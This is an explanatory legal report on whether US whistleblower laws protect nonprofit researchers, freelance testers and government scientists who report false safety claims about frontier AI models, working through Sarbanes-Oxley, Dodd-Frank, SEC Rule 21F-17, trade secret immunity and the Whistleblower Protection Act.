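# Whistleblower protection for people who test frontier AI models

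## Who tests frontier models, and what a whistleblower law does

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time, and only a handful of companies (developers) train them. Before a developer releases a new model, its staff test it for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. Developers also let outside organizations, called evaluators, run their own tests. Evaluators' staff work with unreleased models and learn of test results and accidents that the public may never hear about.

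Whistleblower laws protect people who report wrongdoing or danger from retaliation. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) defines whistleblower protections as safeguards against retaliation for individuals, "generally employees", who report misconduct within an organization. This definition poorly fits people who test another organization's model, because they may have to report an organization they don't work for. Whether a law protects them therefore depends largely on whether it covers contractors and nonprofit staff, and whether it overrides their confidentiality agreements.

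Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, describe what a researcher at an evaluator might see: a developer that publishes only its favorable results, a test whose design understates what the model can do, false figures sent to a regulator, or the release of a system that testers had flagged as dangerous. These examples are possibilities, not known cases. The paper's publisher, the AI Whistleblower Initiative, is a nonprofit that campaigns for stronger protection.

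### The evaluators

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI agents. It has run pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. Most of its income comes from donations. It takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from frontier developers' employees, but it uses large amounts of free model access that the companies provide. It accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. The access agreement, the contract that lets METR test a model, can therefore involve no fee. A statute that protects the staff of a company's contractors may not cover the staff of an organization that the company does not pay.

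Other evaluators are businesses. Apollo Research (2026) began as a nonprofit project and announced in January 2026 that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. It has raised money from investors and is building tools to monitor AI coding agents, and it still evaluates models for frontier developers. Its first target customers for the tools are companies at the frontier of building or using agents, so Apollo could be testing a developer's models while trying to sell that developer its product.

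Developers also hire individuals directly, often specialists in biology or computer security, to try to provoke a model into harmful behavior. These freelance testers are independent contractors, meaning self-employed people working under a contract for services. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel) classifies evaluations by their distance from the developer. In-house work is first-party, contracted work is second-party, and research by people who have no contract with the developer is third-party. Freelance testers are therefore second-party. A nonprofit that has signed an access agreement arguably is too, although *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), like most of the field, calls METR's work third-party. A court would look at the contracts rather than these labels.

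Governments also run evaluators. The UK has the AI Security Institute, the United States has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) inside the Commerce Department, and the European Commission has its AI Office, which buys some of its technical help from METR. The British and American institutes have tested models before release because developers allowed it. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) gives an example of how this dependence can limit testing. The UK institute was unable to properly test the final version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. OpenAI said that version blocked all the serious, verified attempts to get around its cyber safeguards, but the public had no independent confirmation.

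Regulation is likely to put more people in this position. Charnock and colleagues cite the code of practice under the EU's AI Act, which commits its signatories to using qualified external evaluators, and an Illinois law, SB 315, which requires large developers to hire a third party for a yearly audit.

### One false report, three witnesses

An imaginary case makes the legal differences easier to see. Shortly before release, a model fails a test for help with biological weapons: it gives assistance that a safe model would withhold. The developer's published report says that the model passed. One person knows both facts and wants to report them. That person may be:

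- the nonprofit researcher, an employee of a Californian nonprofit that has an unpaid access agreement with the developer;
- the freelance tester, an independent contractor whom the developer hired directly;
- the government scientist, who works at a government institute that tested the model.

All three have the same evidence, but their contractual ties to the developer differ. The freelance tester has a contract with the developer. The nonprofit researcher's only contract is with the nonprofit, as its employee, and the nonprofit has an access agreement with the developer. Gitau and colleagues point out that such a researcher is neither the developer's employee nor its contractor, and that working for a contractor does not make someone a contractor. They find this gap in the main federal bill on the subject, but the problem existed before AI.

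Whistleblower law grew out of employment. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* gives the standard example of a worker who notices that his employer is breaking the law and tells the authorities. Many statutes are worded for this situation. Illinois, for instance, protects an employee who in good faith reports an activity of the *employer* that poses "a substantial and specific danger to employees, public health, or safety". A nonprofit researcher in Illinois who reported a developer's dangerous activity could meet the danger requirement and still be unprotected, because the developer was not the researcher's employer.

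The government scientist also reports on someone other than their employer. In the United States, the main whistleblower statute for federal staff is the Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989. The Congressional Research Service's *The Whistleblower Protection Act (WPA)* (2024) describes it as protecting most civil servants who disclose government illegality, waste and corruption. Disclosing a private company's false safety report does not obviously fit that description.

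### The five parts of a whistleblower law

A whistleblower law has to specify who is protected, what they can report and to whom, which harms they are protected against, and what remedy they can get. A claim generally fails if it doesn't meet all of the law's requirements, however serious the danger reported. Under the Whistleblower Protection Act, for example, the person must be a covered employee, must have made a protected disclosure, and must have suffered a personnel action, meaning an employment decision such as dismissal.

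A whistleblower law's personal scope is the set of people and organizations it protects. Ganz and Koch (2026), in *AI Whistleblowing Law*, a best-practice guide from the same Initiative, would extend it well beyond employees, to former staff, job applicants, consultants, board members and people who help a whistleblower. They would also explicitly cover organizations that assess critical risks and those organizations' employees. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* treats whether to cover contractors as a central question for AI. According to the report, wider coverage may bring more accountability, but it costs more, because developers may have to build reporting channels and legal procedures for people who are not on their payroll.

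Statutes also differ in which reports they protect. Some protect only reports of lawbreaking, while others also protect reports of danger. Before California passed its frontier AI law, SB 53, LawAI described a case close to the imaginary one. Internal tests show that a model can give a bad actor effective help with bioweapons, the company releases it anyway, and a safety tester wants to tell the government. California's general whistleblower statute would protect the tester only if the company's conduct violated some law or regulation. The imaginary case involves both a dangerous model and a false statement about it, and a given law may protect a report of one but not the other. Under most statutes, a witness can be wrong and still be protected, usually as long as a person with similar expertise would have believed the same thing in the same circumstances. This standard is called reasonable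 belief.

Testers face a further legal risk because their job is to say when a model fails. Lawyers call statements made as part of a job "duty speech". Ganz and Koch warn that unless the statute expressly protects duty speech, an employer can argue that the tester was merely doing ordinary work and made no protected disclosure.

A law also specifies who can receive a protected report. Reports to a supervisor, a regulator, a prosecutor or a member of a legislature commonly qualify, but reports to the press or the public are much less safe. LawAI argues that a law protecting every disclosure about frontier models would let a company obtain a rival's secrets by hiring one of its employees. Such a law might also shield the publication of details that help others reproduce a dangerous capability, such as the transcript of a failed biological weapons test. Internal reporting is a problem for the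 nonprofit researcher, whose own director has no power over the false report. The developer's head of safety has that power but works for another company.

Retaliation means the harms the law forbids. The federal bill Gitau and colleagues analyze lists discharge, demotion, suspension, threats, blacklisting and harassment, and they would add action against a worker's immigration status. Most of these are things an employer does. A developer cannot demote someone else's employee, but it can threaten a lawsuit or tell other companies in a small industry not to hire the person.

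The remedies also suit employees better than outside testers. A successful claimant may get the job back, lost wages (sometimes doubled), compensation for other losses and legal costs. Reinstatement is valuable to an employee but less so to a freelance tester whose contract was about to end, and a nonprofit researcher who never worked for the developer has no job there to return to. Under the standard of proof that Ganz and Koch recommend, the claimant must show that the report was a contributing factor in the harm, and the employer must then show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way regardless.

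### Three places for a promise of silence

A witness who meets every condition of a whistleblower statute may still have promised to say nothing. The witness may have made that promise to the evaluator or directly to the developer, or the evaluator may have made it to the developer.

The first kind is part of working for an evaluator. METR (2026) describes six levels of secrecy in its confidentiality measures. It gives each unreleased model an animal codename so that only the researchers on the project know which developer supplied it. New staff practice answering awkward questions in mock interviews, and one rule is not to comment on AI companies based on non-public information. The policy is meant to prevent leaks, but a researcher who follows it may reasonably wonder whether a report to a regulator would count as one.

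The promise between evaluator and developer is usually a non-disclosure agreement. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) lists such agreements, engagement letters and agreed rules of conduct among the legal safeguards that make developers willing to grant deeper access. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under what it called a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the published account. METR said that the review had not altered its conclusions and that checking for leaked trade secrets was reasonable. But it acknowledged that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. Under similar terms, the nonprofit in the imaginary case might be unable to correct the false report publicly. Any correction would then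 depend on what the individual researcher could lawfully tell the authorities.

A developer's own employees and freelancers normally promise confidentiality directly to the developer. In the best-known example, OpenAI made departing employees sign broad non-disclosure and non-disparagement terms or lose equity they had already earned, until the practice became public in 2024. An evaluator's employee may be asked to sign a similar agreement on becoming an embedded evaluator, someone who works inside the developer with access close to that of its staff.

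| Witness | Contract with the developer | Who has promised confidentiality to whom |
|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit researcher | None; the nonprofit has an unpaid access agreement | Researcher to nonprofit, and nonprofit to developer |
| Freelance tester | Contract for services | Tester to developer |
| Government scientist | None; the institute has an arrangement with the developer | Scientist to institute, and institute to developer |

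It matters which contract contains the promise, because a contract ordinarily binds only its parties. If the nonprofit researcher goes to a regulator, the developer may be able to sue the nonprofit for breaching the access agreement, but it needs another ground to sue the researcher. Trade secret law can provide one, since it applies even to people who have signed nothing, but federal law makes an exception for confidential reports of suspected lawbreaking to officials or a lawyer.

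Legislatures have two main tools against such promises. A non-waiver clause prevents contracts from taking away the rights a statute gives. Without one, LawAI warns, a company can neutralize a whistleblower statute by requiring broad non-disclosure agreements. An anti-impediment rule goes further and forbids agreements that discourage reporting, even if nobody has yet reported anything or suffered retaliation. Both tools apply most easily to a promise the whistleblower made personally. A promise by the nonprofit is harder to invalidate. If the statute gives rights only to individuals, the nonprofit has none to waive, and its agreement with the developer may remain enforceable even where the researcher's own promise is not.

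### When the developer punishes the organization

A developer that resents an evaluator's findings can retaliate by no longer sharing its models. Statutes built around employment generally do not treat this as retaliation, because no individual has lost a job.

Evaluators are clearly aware that developers could cut off their access. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), an assessment of AI agents inside four developers, states that METR relies on strong working relationships with companies and that this affected both the design of the assessment and judgments made during it. Any participant could withdraw silently before approving the use of its non-public information. METR also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it stands by its conclusions. In Lost Coast Outpost's *‘Evaluators’ Are Supposed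 to Keep AI From Killing Us All. No Pressure* (2026), Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a member of the California State Assembly, says evaluators told her they must be careful "because we want them to let us back in". Neither account describes a developer cutting off an evaluator, but both are evidence that evaluators are cautious in advance. Such caution is harder to detect than retaliation, and no retaliation claim would cover it.

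One kind of retaliation can also lead to the other. Suppose the nonprofit researcher reports the false statement and the developer ends the nonprofit's access. The nonprofit can no longer do much of its work, so its managers have a reason to get rid of the researcher. If they do, an ordinary employment statute might give the researcher a claim, but the claim would be against the nonprofit, which had no part in the original wrong.

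Gitau and colleagues would address this by widening two definitions in the federal bill. Protected "persons" would include organizations, and the ban on retaliation would bind any entity whose written contract, paid or unpaid, lets it influence a covered person's work for the developer. Charnock and colleagues want testing agreements to fix access rights in advance, provide a safe harbor (a promise not to sue over good-faith testing within the agreed scope), and protect individual evaluators against retaliation by either the developer or their own organization. They concede that whistleblowing terms may add to developers' liability and that defining which events an evaluator could report is difficult. As long as testing is voluntary, a developer can refuse to sign an agreement with such terms.

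## US federal law for private workers before any AI statute

Congress has passed whistleblower laws for particular industries, including aviation, nuclear power, mining and food safety (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025, *Whistleblower protections for AI employees*). It has not passed one for AI, so a private evaluator's staff have to rely on federal laws that Congress wrote mainly to protect investors, trade secrets and criminal investigations.

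### Section 806 and the employees of contractors

Section 806 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act comes closest to covering an outside tester. Congress passed the act in 2002, after the energy company Enron collapsed because of an accounting fraud in which its outside accountants, Arthur Andersen, had taken part. The section (18 U.S.C. 1514A, in GovInfo's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*) bars public companies and any "officer, employee, contractor, subcontractor, or agent" of one from discharging, demoting, suspending, threatening, harassing or otherwise discriminating against an employee for reporting certain kinds of fraud.

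The list covers mail, wire, bank and securities fraud, and violations of Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rules or of federal law on fraud against shareholders. The employee need only reasonably believe that one of these has occurred. The employee must report it to a federal regulatory or law enforcement agency, to a member or committee of Congress, or to a supervisor or someone else "working for the employer" who has authority to investigate.

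An employee who suffers retaliation has 180 days to file a complaint with the Labor Department's Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). If the department has not made a final decision within 180 days of the complaint, the employee can go to federal court. The employee must show that the report contributed to the punishment but need not prove retaliatory intent, as the Supreme Court confirmed in 2024. The remedies are reinstatement, back pay with interest, and compensation for other losses, including legal costs. No agreement can waive these rights, and an employer cannot use an arbitration clause signed in advance to keep the dispute out of court.

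The whistleblower provision of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act could be read to protect only a public company's employees, or to also protect a contractor's employees from retaliation by the contractor. In *Lawson v. FMR LLC* (2014), the Supreme Court chose the broader reading.

The two plaintiffs had worked for private firms that advised and managed Fidelity's mutual funds. The funds were public companies but had no employees of their own, as is common in that industry. One plaintiff had warned that accounting methods overstated the funds' expenses. The other had raised concerns about errors in a draft SEC filing. Both said their employers had punished them for it.

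The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of New York described the majority's reasoning in detail in *Anthony v. Northwestern Mutual Life Insurance Co* (2015). The majority held that a sentence forbidding a contractor to discharge "an employee" naturally refers to the contractor's own employee, since a contractor can rarely demote or dismiss the staff of the public company it serves. The history of the act supported this reading, because fear of retaliation had kept employees of Enron's contractors from speaking up. Under the narrower reading, which protected only the public company's employees, a contractor could have fired its own employee for reporting a fraud that the contractor had designed.

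The Supreme Court decided *Lawson v. FMR LLC* by six votes to three, according to SCOTUSblog. Justice Sonia Sotomayor argued in dissent that the majority had opened the statute to almost anyone. In a passage reproduced on JD Supra, she imagined a babysitter suing a parent who works at Walmart for dismissing the babysitter after hearing that the parent's son might have taken part in an online fraud. According to another JD Supra commentary, she also thought that Congress had left oversight of outside professionals to expert regulators, such as the SEC for lawyers. That argument is weaker for AI evaluators, who have no comparable federal regulator.

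Four of the six justices in the majority answered the dissent by pointing to limits that the government's lawyers had proposed. Under these limits, a business might count as a contractor only if its contract takes a significant period to perform, and its employees might be protected only when reporting on its work for the public company. The other two justices, Antonin Scalia and Clarence Thomas, saw no basis for these limits in the statute's text. Morgan Lewis' *SOX Protections for Employees of Public Companies’ Contractors and Subcontractors* (2014) notes that the Court did not decide the limits because the plaintiffs' case was a mainstream one.

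An earlier case is closer to AI testing. Thomas Spinner worked for a private auditing firm, which assigned him to audit a listed property company full time and later dismissed him. According to the law firm Seyfarth, the Labor Department's Administrative Review Board, which hears appeals in these cases, held in 2012 that section 806 covers employees of such firms. Spinner's position resembled that of an outside tester of a developer's model, except that the property company had hired his firm for the audit.

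### How trial courts have narrowed the ruling

Federal trial courts have since applied the suggested limits as rules. In *Gibney v. Evolution Marketing Research* (2014), a consultant had reported that his firm was overbilling the drug company Merck. A federal court in Pennsylvania found the question close but dismissed his claim, reasoning that the act is aimed at fraud by public companies, not fraud against them.

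The *Anthony* court added a second restriction. Mary Anthony supervised compliance at a private firm that sold mutual funds, and she said it fired her for reporting colleagues who traded without proper registration. The court dismissed her claim because she had worked for the firm's clients rather than the funds, and the misconduct she reported was the firm's own. The court would protect a contractor's employee only when that person is "functionally acting as an employee of a public company" and witnesses fraud by that company.

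The accounting firm Grant Thornton dismissed Ann Marie Reyher seven weeks after hiring her. She had complained about irregularities in the tax affairs of four clients, none of which she identified as a public company. In *Reyher v. Grant Thornton, LLP* (2017), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania held that the firm's unrelated contracts with public companies could not bring her complaints within section 806.

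Zuckerman Law, a firm that represents whistleblowers, argues in *SOX Protection for Contractors Limited to Disclosures About Wrongdoing at Publicly-Traded Companies* that *Gibney* and *Anthony* restrict protection too much. If a private company lies about its finances while a public company is buying it, the buyer's shareholders lose money even though the buyer is the victim. The firm thinks the law should protect a contractor's employee who discovers the lie while reviewing the deal. This reading seems closer to the statute's text, which does not specify who must have committed the fraud. *Gibney* and *Anthony* are trial court rulings, so other courts are free to disagree with them.

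### Does section 806 reach evaluators?

Section 806 can help the nonprofit researcher in the imaginary case only if it covers the developer. It applies to companies that have securities registered with the SEC or must file regular reports there, which in practice usually means companies with a stock listing. Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Alphabet qualify. Google DeepMind also qualifies, because a 2010 amendment added subsidiaries whose results appear in the parent's consolidated accounts. Anthropic has qualified since November 19, 2026, when it went public, as the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). Two researchers at the same nonprofit could therefore have different rights if they tested different companies' models.

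For a new listing such as Anthropic's, the timing of the retaliation may also matter. The ban applies to a company "with" registered securities, which suggests that it doesn't cover retaliation before registration. A researcher who reported something before the listing and faced retaliation afterward would have a better argument, but no court has considered such a case about an AI developer.

The nonprofit must also be the developer's "contractor", a word that section 806 does not define. It is uncertain whether a nonprofit with an unpaid access agreement qualifies. According to Proskauer's *ARB Affirms Dismissal of SOX Whistleblower Claim Against Non-Public Companies*, the Labor Department's board found that a group of employers were not contractors despite their ties to two public companies. An administrative judge had already found that the employee who complained provided no services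 to a public company. If providing services is what matters, an evaluator can argue that it gives the developer an expert test of its product in exchange for valuable access.

The counterargument is that a nonprofit testing a model for the public's benefit deals with the developer without working for it. A 2018 federal appeals court case gives this some support. According to a Department of Labor case digest, the court doubted, without deciding, that a union became an airline's "contractor" under the aviation whistleblower law merely by signing a collective bargaining agreement. A two-week evaluation might also fall short of the "significant period" mentioned in *Lawson*. The *Anthony* test fits independent evaluation badly, because the more independent an evaluator is, the less its staff resemble the developer's employees. No court has decided whether an unpaid access agreement makes an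 evaluator a contractor.

The report must then concern one of the listed kinds of fraud. A developer's false statement that its model passed a biological weapons safety test might be fraud, but the model's dangerous ability itself is not. In *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, Bullock and Arnold (2025) consider it highly uncertain whether a company would break the law by misrepresenting its safety tests after finding that a new model can plan devastating cyberattacks. The case for illegality is stronger if the company is publicly traded, because shareholders may rely on what it says about its main product.

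A recent ruling suggests that courts will accept this kind of connection. Berkman (2026), in *Federal judge tosses SOX whistleblower retaliation claim*, reports on an executive at a listed technology company who objected to planned claims that a product worked in "real time". The judge accepted that he could reasonably believe the claims would mislead shareholders, but he lost because he had not shown that his employer knew he was engaged in protected whistleblowing. A tester who reports a false safety result would therefore do well to say explicitly that it may mislead investors. But a developer may not have deceived anyone if it publishes nothing about a dangerous result and has no duty to disclose it.

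Protection under the statute also depends on whom the researcher tells. An email to the developer's head of safety is not clearly protected, because that person does not work for the researcher's employer. A report to the researcher's own director is more likely to be protected.

Even if the researcher meets every condition, *Lawson* provides a claim against the nonprofit, not the developer. This would help if the nonprofit fired the researcher to preserve its access to models, but not if the developer told other companies not to hire the researcher. Staff outside the United States face a further obstacle. Proskauer's *DC District Court Dismisses SOX Whistleblower Retaliation Claim* describes a systems administrator who worked for an American company at a US base in Germany. The court held that section 806 did not apply because he lived and worked abroad. It probably wouldn't apply to an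 evaluator's employee in London either.

The freelance tester has a direct contract with the developer but may be worse off. In *Moody v. American National Insurance Company* (2020), an independent insurance agent had complained to a listed insurer's board about alleged securities violations. The insurer removed him from an advisory board and canceled contracts with his agency. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas dismissed his claim because section 806 protects "an employee", and the person suing must be an employee of the defendant.

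OSHA's regulations, however, define an employee to include "an individual whose employment could be affected by a covered person". That might help a freelancer, or a nonprofit researcher whose job depends on the developer's goodwill. But the *Moody* court declined to follow the definition, and gave little weight to a decision by a Minnesota magistrate judge who had treated an independent contractor as an employee without explaining why. A freelancer could also argue that they were an employee despite the contract's label, because the developer controlled the work as an employer would. A tester on a staffing agency's payroll, by contrast, would be a contractor's employee and might have a claim against the agency.

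### Reporting to the SEC

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 also forbids an "employer" to retaliate against a whistleblower, defined as an individual who gives the SEC information about a violation of the securities laws. Since a 2018 Supreme Court decision, telling only a supervisor is not enough. The report to the SEC must also come in time. Proskauer's *Colorado Federal Court Dismisses SOX and Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Claims Emphasizing Administrative Prerequisites* describes a 2025 case that failed partly because the employee had not contacted the SEC while she still had her job.

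Dodd-Frank may protect the nonprofit researcher better than section 806. Its ban on retaliation applies to employers generally, so the researcher would not need to prove that the nonprofit is the developer's contractor. The developer also need not be publicly listed, because securities law forbids lying to private investors too. No court has applied the act to an AI evaluator's employee, and the freelance tester would again have to show an employment relationship.

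SEC Rule 21F-17, adopted in 2011, prohibits any action to impede an individual from communicating directly with SEC staff about a possible securities violation, including enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The rule makes an exception for certain information covered by a lawyer's duties to a client. It is the model for anti-impediment rules in other fields. Gitau and colleagues propose copying it into the federal AI bill, and the 2024 complaint about OpenAI's employment agreements relied on it.

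The SEC brought its first case under the rule in 2015, against KBR, an engineering company that made witnesses in internal investigations sign a confidentiality statement. Witnesses who discussed their interviews without the legal department's permission could face discipline, including dismissal. The SEC knew of no one the statement had stopped from reporting, but KBR still paid a $130,000 penalty and changed the wording.

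The rule also protects people who are not employees. In January 2024 J.P. Morgan Securities paid $18 million over confidentiality agreements that let clients answer the SEC's questions but not contact it themselves. By the same reasoning, a developer should not be able to stop a freelance tester or an evaluator's employee from contacting the SEC. The rule binds evaluators too, so a nonprofit that requires its staff to get permission before discussing a developer with outsiders should exempt reports to the SEC.

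The rule's effect on the nonprofit's own promise to the developer is less clear. The rule protects communications by an "individual", so the nonprofit cannot claim its protection for a report it makes as an organization. But suppose the researcher writes to the SEC and the developer threatens to sue the nonprofit for breaching the access agreement. The SEC could argue that the threat impedes an individual because it would put pressure on the researcher. No court has decided this point. Only the SEC can enforce the rule, so a tester who loses work cannot use it to claim compensation.

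### Trade secrets

A developer can sue even the nonprofit researcher, who has no contract with it, over trade secrets, but the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 limits such suits. Under 18 U.S.C. 1833(b), an individual is immune from criminal and civil liability under federal and state trade secret law for disclosing a trade secret in confidence to a federal, state or local official, or to a lawyer, "solely for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law". The immunity also covers disclosing a trade secret in a court filing made under seal.

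This immunity suits outside testers unusually well because it covers any "individual". The act's definition of "employee", which includes contractors and consultants, matters mainly for a separate duty to give notice. Employers must mention the immunity in their confidentiality agreements with all of these workers. An employer that omits the notice cannot recover punitive damages or legal fees from that worker in a suit under the act. A freelance tester should therefore find the notice in the contract with the developer, and a nonprofit's researcher should find it in the contract with the nonprofit.

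Someone who reports a concern about AI will not always need this immunity. Wilson and colleagues argue that a safety procedure could be a trade secret while its result, such as a finding of serious risk, may not be. The nonprofit researcher could tell an official that the model failed without explaining how it works. The immunity matters more for test transcripts or technical details, which the researcher might need to prove the claim.

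It has several limits:

- It covers liability under trade secret law and does not mention claims for breach of contract. A developer could still sue the freelance tester over a confidentiality agreement. Bullock and Arnold think that such a suit might fail under state law, but that the threat alone could keep people quiet.
- It requires a suspected violation of law. A dangerous model that breaks no law is outside it. The violation can be of state law, however, and California's SB 53 forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, so a report of the false test result would probably qualify.
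- It protects individuals, so the nonprofit gains nothing from it as an organization.
- It does not authorize someone to break into files that they had no right to open.

A person may also have to prove in court that the immunity applies. In *Unum Group v. Loftus* (2016), an insurance company sued an employee who had taken documents and given them to his lawyer. He invoked the immunity, but the court refused to dismiss the case at the outset because it could not yet tell what he had taken or whether he had used it only to report wrongdoing. A tester who copies an entire project folder would take a greater risk than one who copies only the pages that show the wrongdoing.

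### A crime that nonprofits can commit too

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act also made some retaliation a federal crime, punishable by up to ten years in prison. Under 18 U.S.C. 1513(e), it is a crime to intentionally harm anyone, including by interfering with their employment or livelihood, in retaliation for giving a law enforcement officer truthful information about a possible federal offense. The provision applies to any offender, including nonprofits and unlisted developers, and it could apply to a developer that blacklists someone else's employee.

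The provision is narrower in other respects. The information must be truthful, whereas section 806 protects reasonable mistakes. The definition of a law enforcement officer, also in GovInfo's text, covers federal officials and advisers with legal authority to prevent, detect, investigate or prosecute offenses. The US attorney general plainly fits that definition, although Gitau and colleagues say that reports to Congress or "an Attorney General" would not count. They are right about state attorneys general. Enforcement also depends on prosecutors, since courts have generally not allowed victims to sue under the provision.

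### Where the two private witnesses could send a report

Which of these rules apply depends on who receives the worker's report. The table assumes that the report concerns a violation the statutes cover, such as securities fraud. The less certain entries are inferences from the statutes' wording.

| Recipient | Section 806 | Rule 21F-17 | Trade secret immunity | 18 U.S.C. 1513(e) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
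| SEC | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| FBI | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| CAISI | Doubtful | No | Yes | Probably not |
| Member of Congress | Yes | No | Probably | No |
| State attorney general | No | No | Yes | No |

CAISI, the government's AI testing center, is well placed to understand a model's failed biological weapons test, but it is neither a regulator nor a law enforcement agency. The SEC is the safest recipient for a report, although its expertise is in securities. Both witnesses would therefore have a legal reason to describe a public safety problem as a deception of investors.

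If the nonprofit fires the researcher for reporting the false result to the SEC, the researcher has a plausible Dodd-Frank claim and a less certain one under section 806. If the developer responds by ending the nonprofit's access, neither statute clearly provides a remedy. If the freelance tester made the same report, the tester would have good protection against enforcement of the confidentiality agreement and against a trade secret suit. But if the developer then stopped offering the tester work, *Moody* suggests the tester would have no claim under section 806.

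## Government evaluators and their contractors, 2023 to 2026

The British government launched the first state evaluator of frontier models, the AI Safety Institute, around the time of its Bletchley Park summit in November 2023. The United States announced its own institute the same week and placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department. The British body changed its name to the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) that June.

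Government evaluators' employees are civil servants, and the British ones work in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The government scientist in the imaginary case, unlike the nonprofit researcher, therefore has a whistleblower statute that plainly covers the job. Whether the statute covers a report about a company is uncertain, especially in the United States. Governments also pay for technical work by outside organizations, whose staff come under different rules.

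### What a CAISI scientist can report

The Whistleblower Protection Act covers applicants, new hires on probation and permanent staff, and it forbids retaliatory personnel actions and threats of them. To be protected, a person must reasonably believe that the information they disclose shows a violation of "any law, rule, or regulation", gross mismanagement, a gross waste of funds, an abuse of authority, or "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety" (5 U.S.C. 2302(b)(8)).

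The wrongdoing in this list need not be the government's own. But the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals, held in *Covington v. Department of the Interior* (2023) that a report of wrongdoing by an outside body is protected only if the wrongdoing implicates the federal government's interests and good name. The developer's false report would have a fair chance of meeting this test if it claimed that CAISI's tests supported its conclusion. The link to the government's interests would be stronger still if the developer had sent the false result to CAISI, because knowingly making a material false statement to a federal agency is a crime. If the developer merely published a misleading summary of its own tests, the board might treat this as a private matter.

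The scientist could instead report the danger. The leading case on that standard concerns Teresa Chambers, the chief of the US Park Police, who told *The Washington Post* in 2003 that understaffing had made parks and parkways less safe. She lost her job, and the board ordered her reinstatement in 2011 after years of litigation. In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2008), the Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit told the board to consider how likely the harm is, how soon it may occur and how serious it would be. A danger that arises only under speculative or improbable conditions doesn't qualify.

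A model's failure on a biological weapons test is strong evidence that the potential harm is serious and, shortly before release, that it could come soon. Likelihood is harder to show, because the harm depends on a malicious user who also has the materials and skill to act on the model's help. A scientist would have a stronger case by reporting that the model gave correct instructions for a step that usually defeats amateurs, and will be released in days, than by reporting that someone might one day misuse it. It is also unclear how the *Covington* limit, which concerns wrongdoing, applies to a report about a dangerous private product that breaks no law.

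The act treats some disagreements as ordinary policy disputes. If CAISI's managers lawfully decide not to publish the test result, the act protects an objecting scientist only if the scientist reasonably believes that the decision itself shows one of the listed wrongs or dangers.

Federal law generally protects duty speech. But employees whose principal job is to regularly investigate and disclose wrongdoing must also prove, unlike other employees, that an official acted in reprisal for the disclosure. This extra requirement seems meant for auditors and investigators. It probably doesn't apply to a scientist who measures what models can do, though an agency could argue that it applies to someone who checks developers' claims. S. 4100, a Senate bill introduced in March 2026, would clarify the protection of duty speech. It was still in committee, according to PolicySoup's *Clarify whistleblower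 protections for duty speech disclosures*.

### Trade secrets and the choice of recipient

Federal employees, unlike most private-sector employees, can have protection for disclosures to journalists. The act covers "any disclosure" of the listed kinds, whoever receives it, unless a law specifically prohibits the disclosure or an executive order requires secrecy for national defense or foreign affairs. The Trade Secrets Act (18 U.S.C. 1905) may put much of what a CAISI scientist knows about an unreleased model under the first exception.

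This criminal statute is separate from the Defend Trade Secrets Act. It punishes federal employees who, without legal authority, reveal information they learned on the job about a company's "trade secrets, processes, operations, style of work, or apparatus". The penalty is a fine, up to a year in prison, or both, plus mandatory removal from the job.

In *Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean* (2015), the Supreme Court decided what "specifically prohibited by law" means. In July 2003 the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) briefed Robert MacLean and other federal air marshals about a possible hijacking plot, and within days it canceled overnight missions from Las Vegas. A supervisor told MacLean that this was to save money on hotels. MacLean complained to the supervisor and to the inspector general's office without result, and then told a reporter. Members of Congress protested,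 and the agency reversed the decision within a day. After discovering that MacLean was the source, it fired him in 2006 for revealing sensitive security information.

TSA regulations forbade the disclosure, but the Court ruled for MacLean by seven votes to two, holding that a regulation is not "law" for this purpose. The Court reasoned that "law" had to mean something narrower than "law, rule, or regulation", which Congress had used elsewhere in the same provision. The government also relied on a statute that told the agency to make rules against disclosing information harmful to transport security. The majority answered that this statute left the agency to decide what to keep secret and so prohibited nothing by itself. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Anthony Kennedy, argued in dissent that Congress had required the agency to prevent such disclosures, so the prohibition came from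 the statute.

For a CAISI scientist, the ruling means that a statute can remove protection, but a NIST policy or a promise in CAISI's agreement with a developer cannot do so by itself. The Trade Secrets Act is a stronger candidate than the provision in *MacLean* because it forbids disclosure directly and describes the information it covers. A scientist might reply that it forbids only disclosures "not authorized by law" and that the Whistleblower Protection Act authorizes theirs. That argument is somewhat circular, since the Whistleblower Protection Act protects public disclosures only if no other statute prohibits them. *MacLean* did not settle the point, and anyone who tested it would risk prosecution as well as their job.

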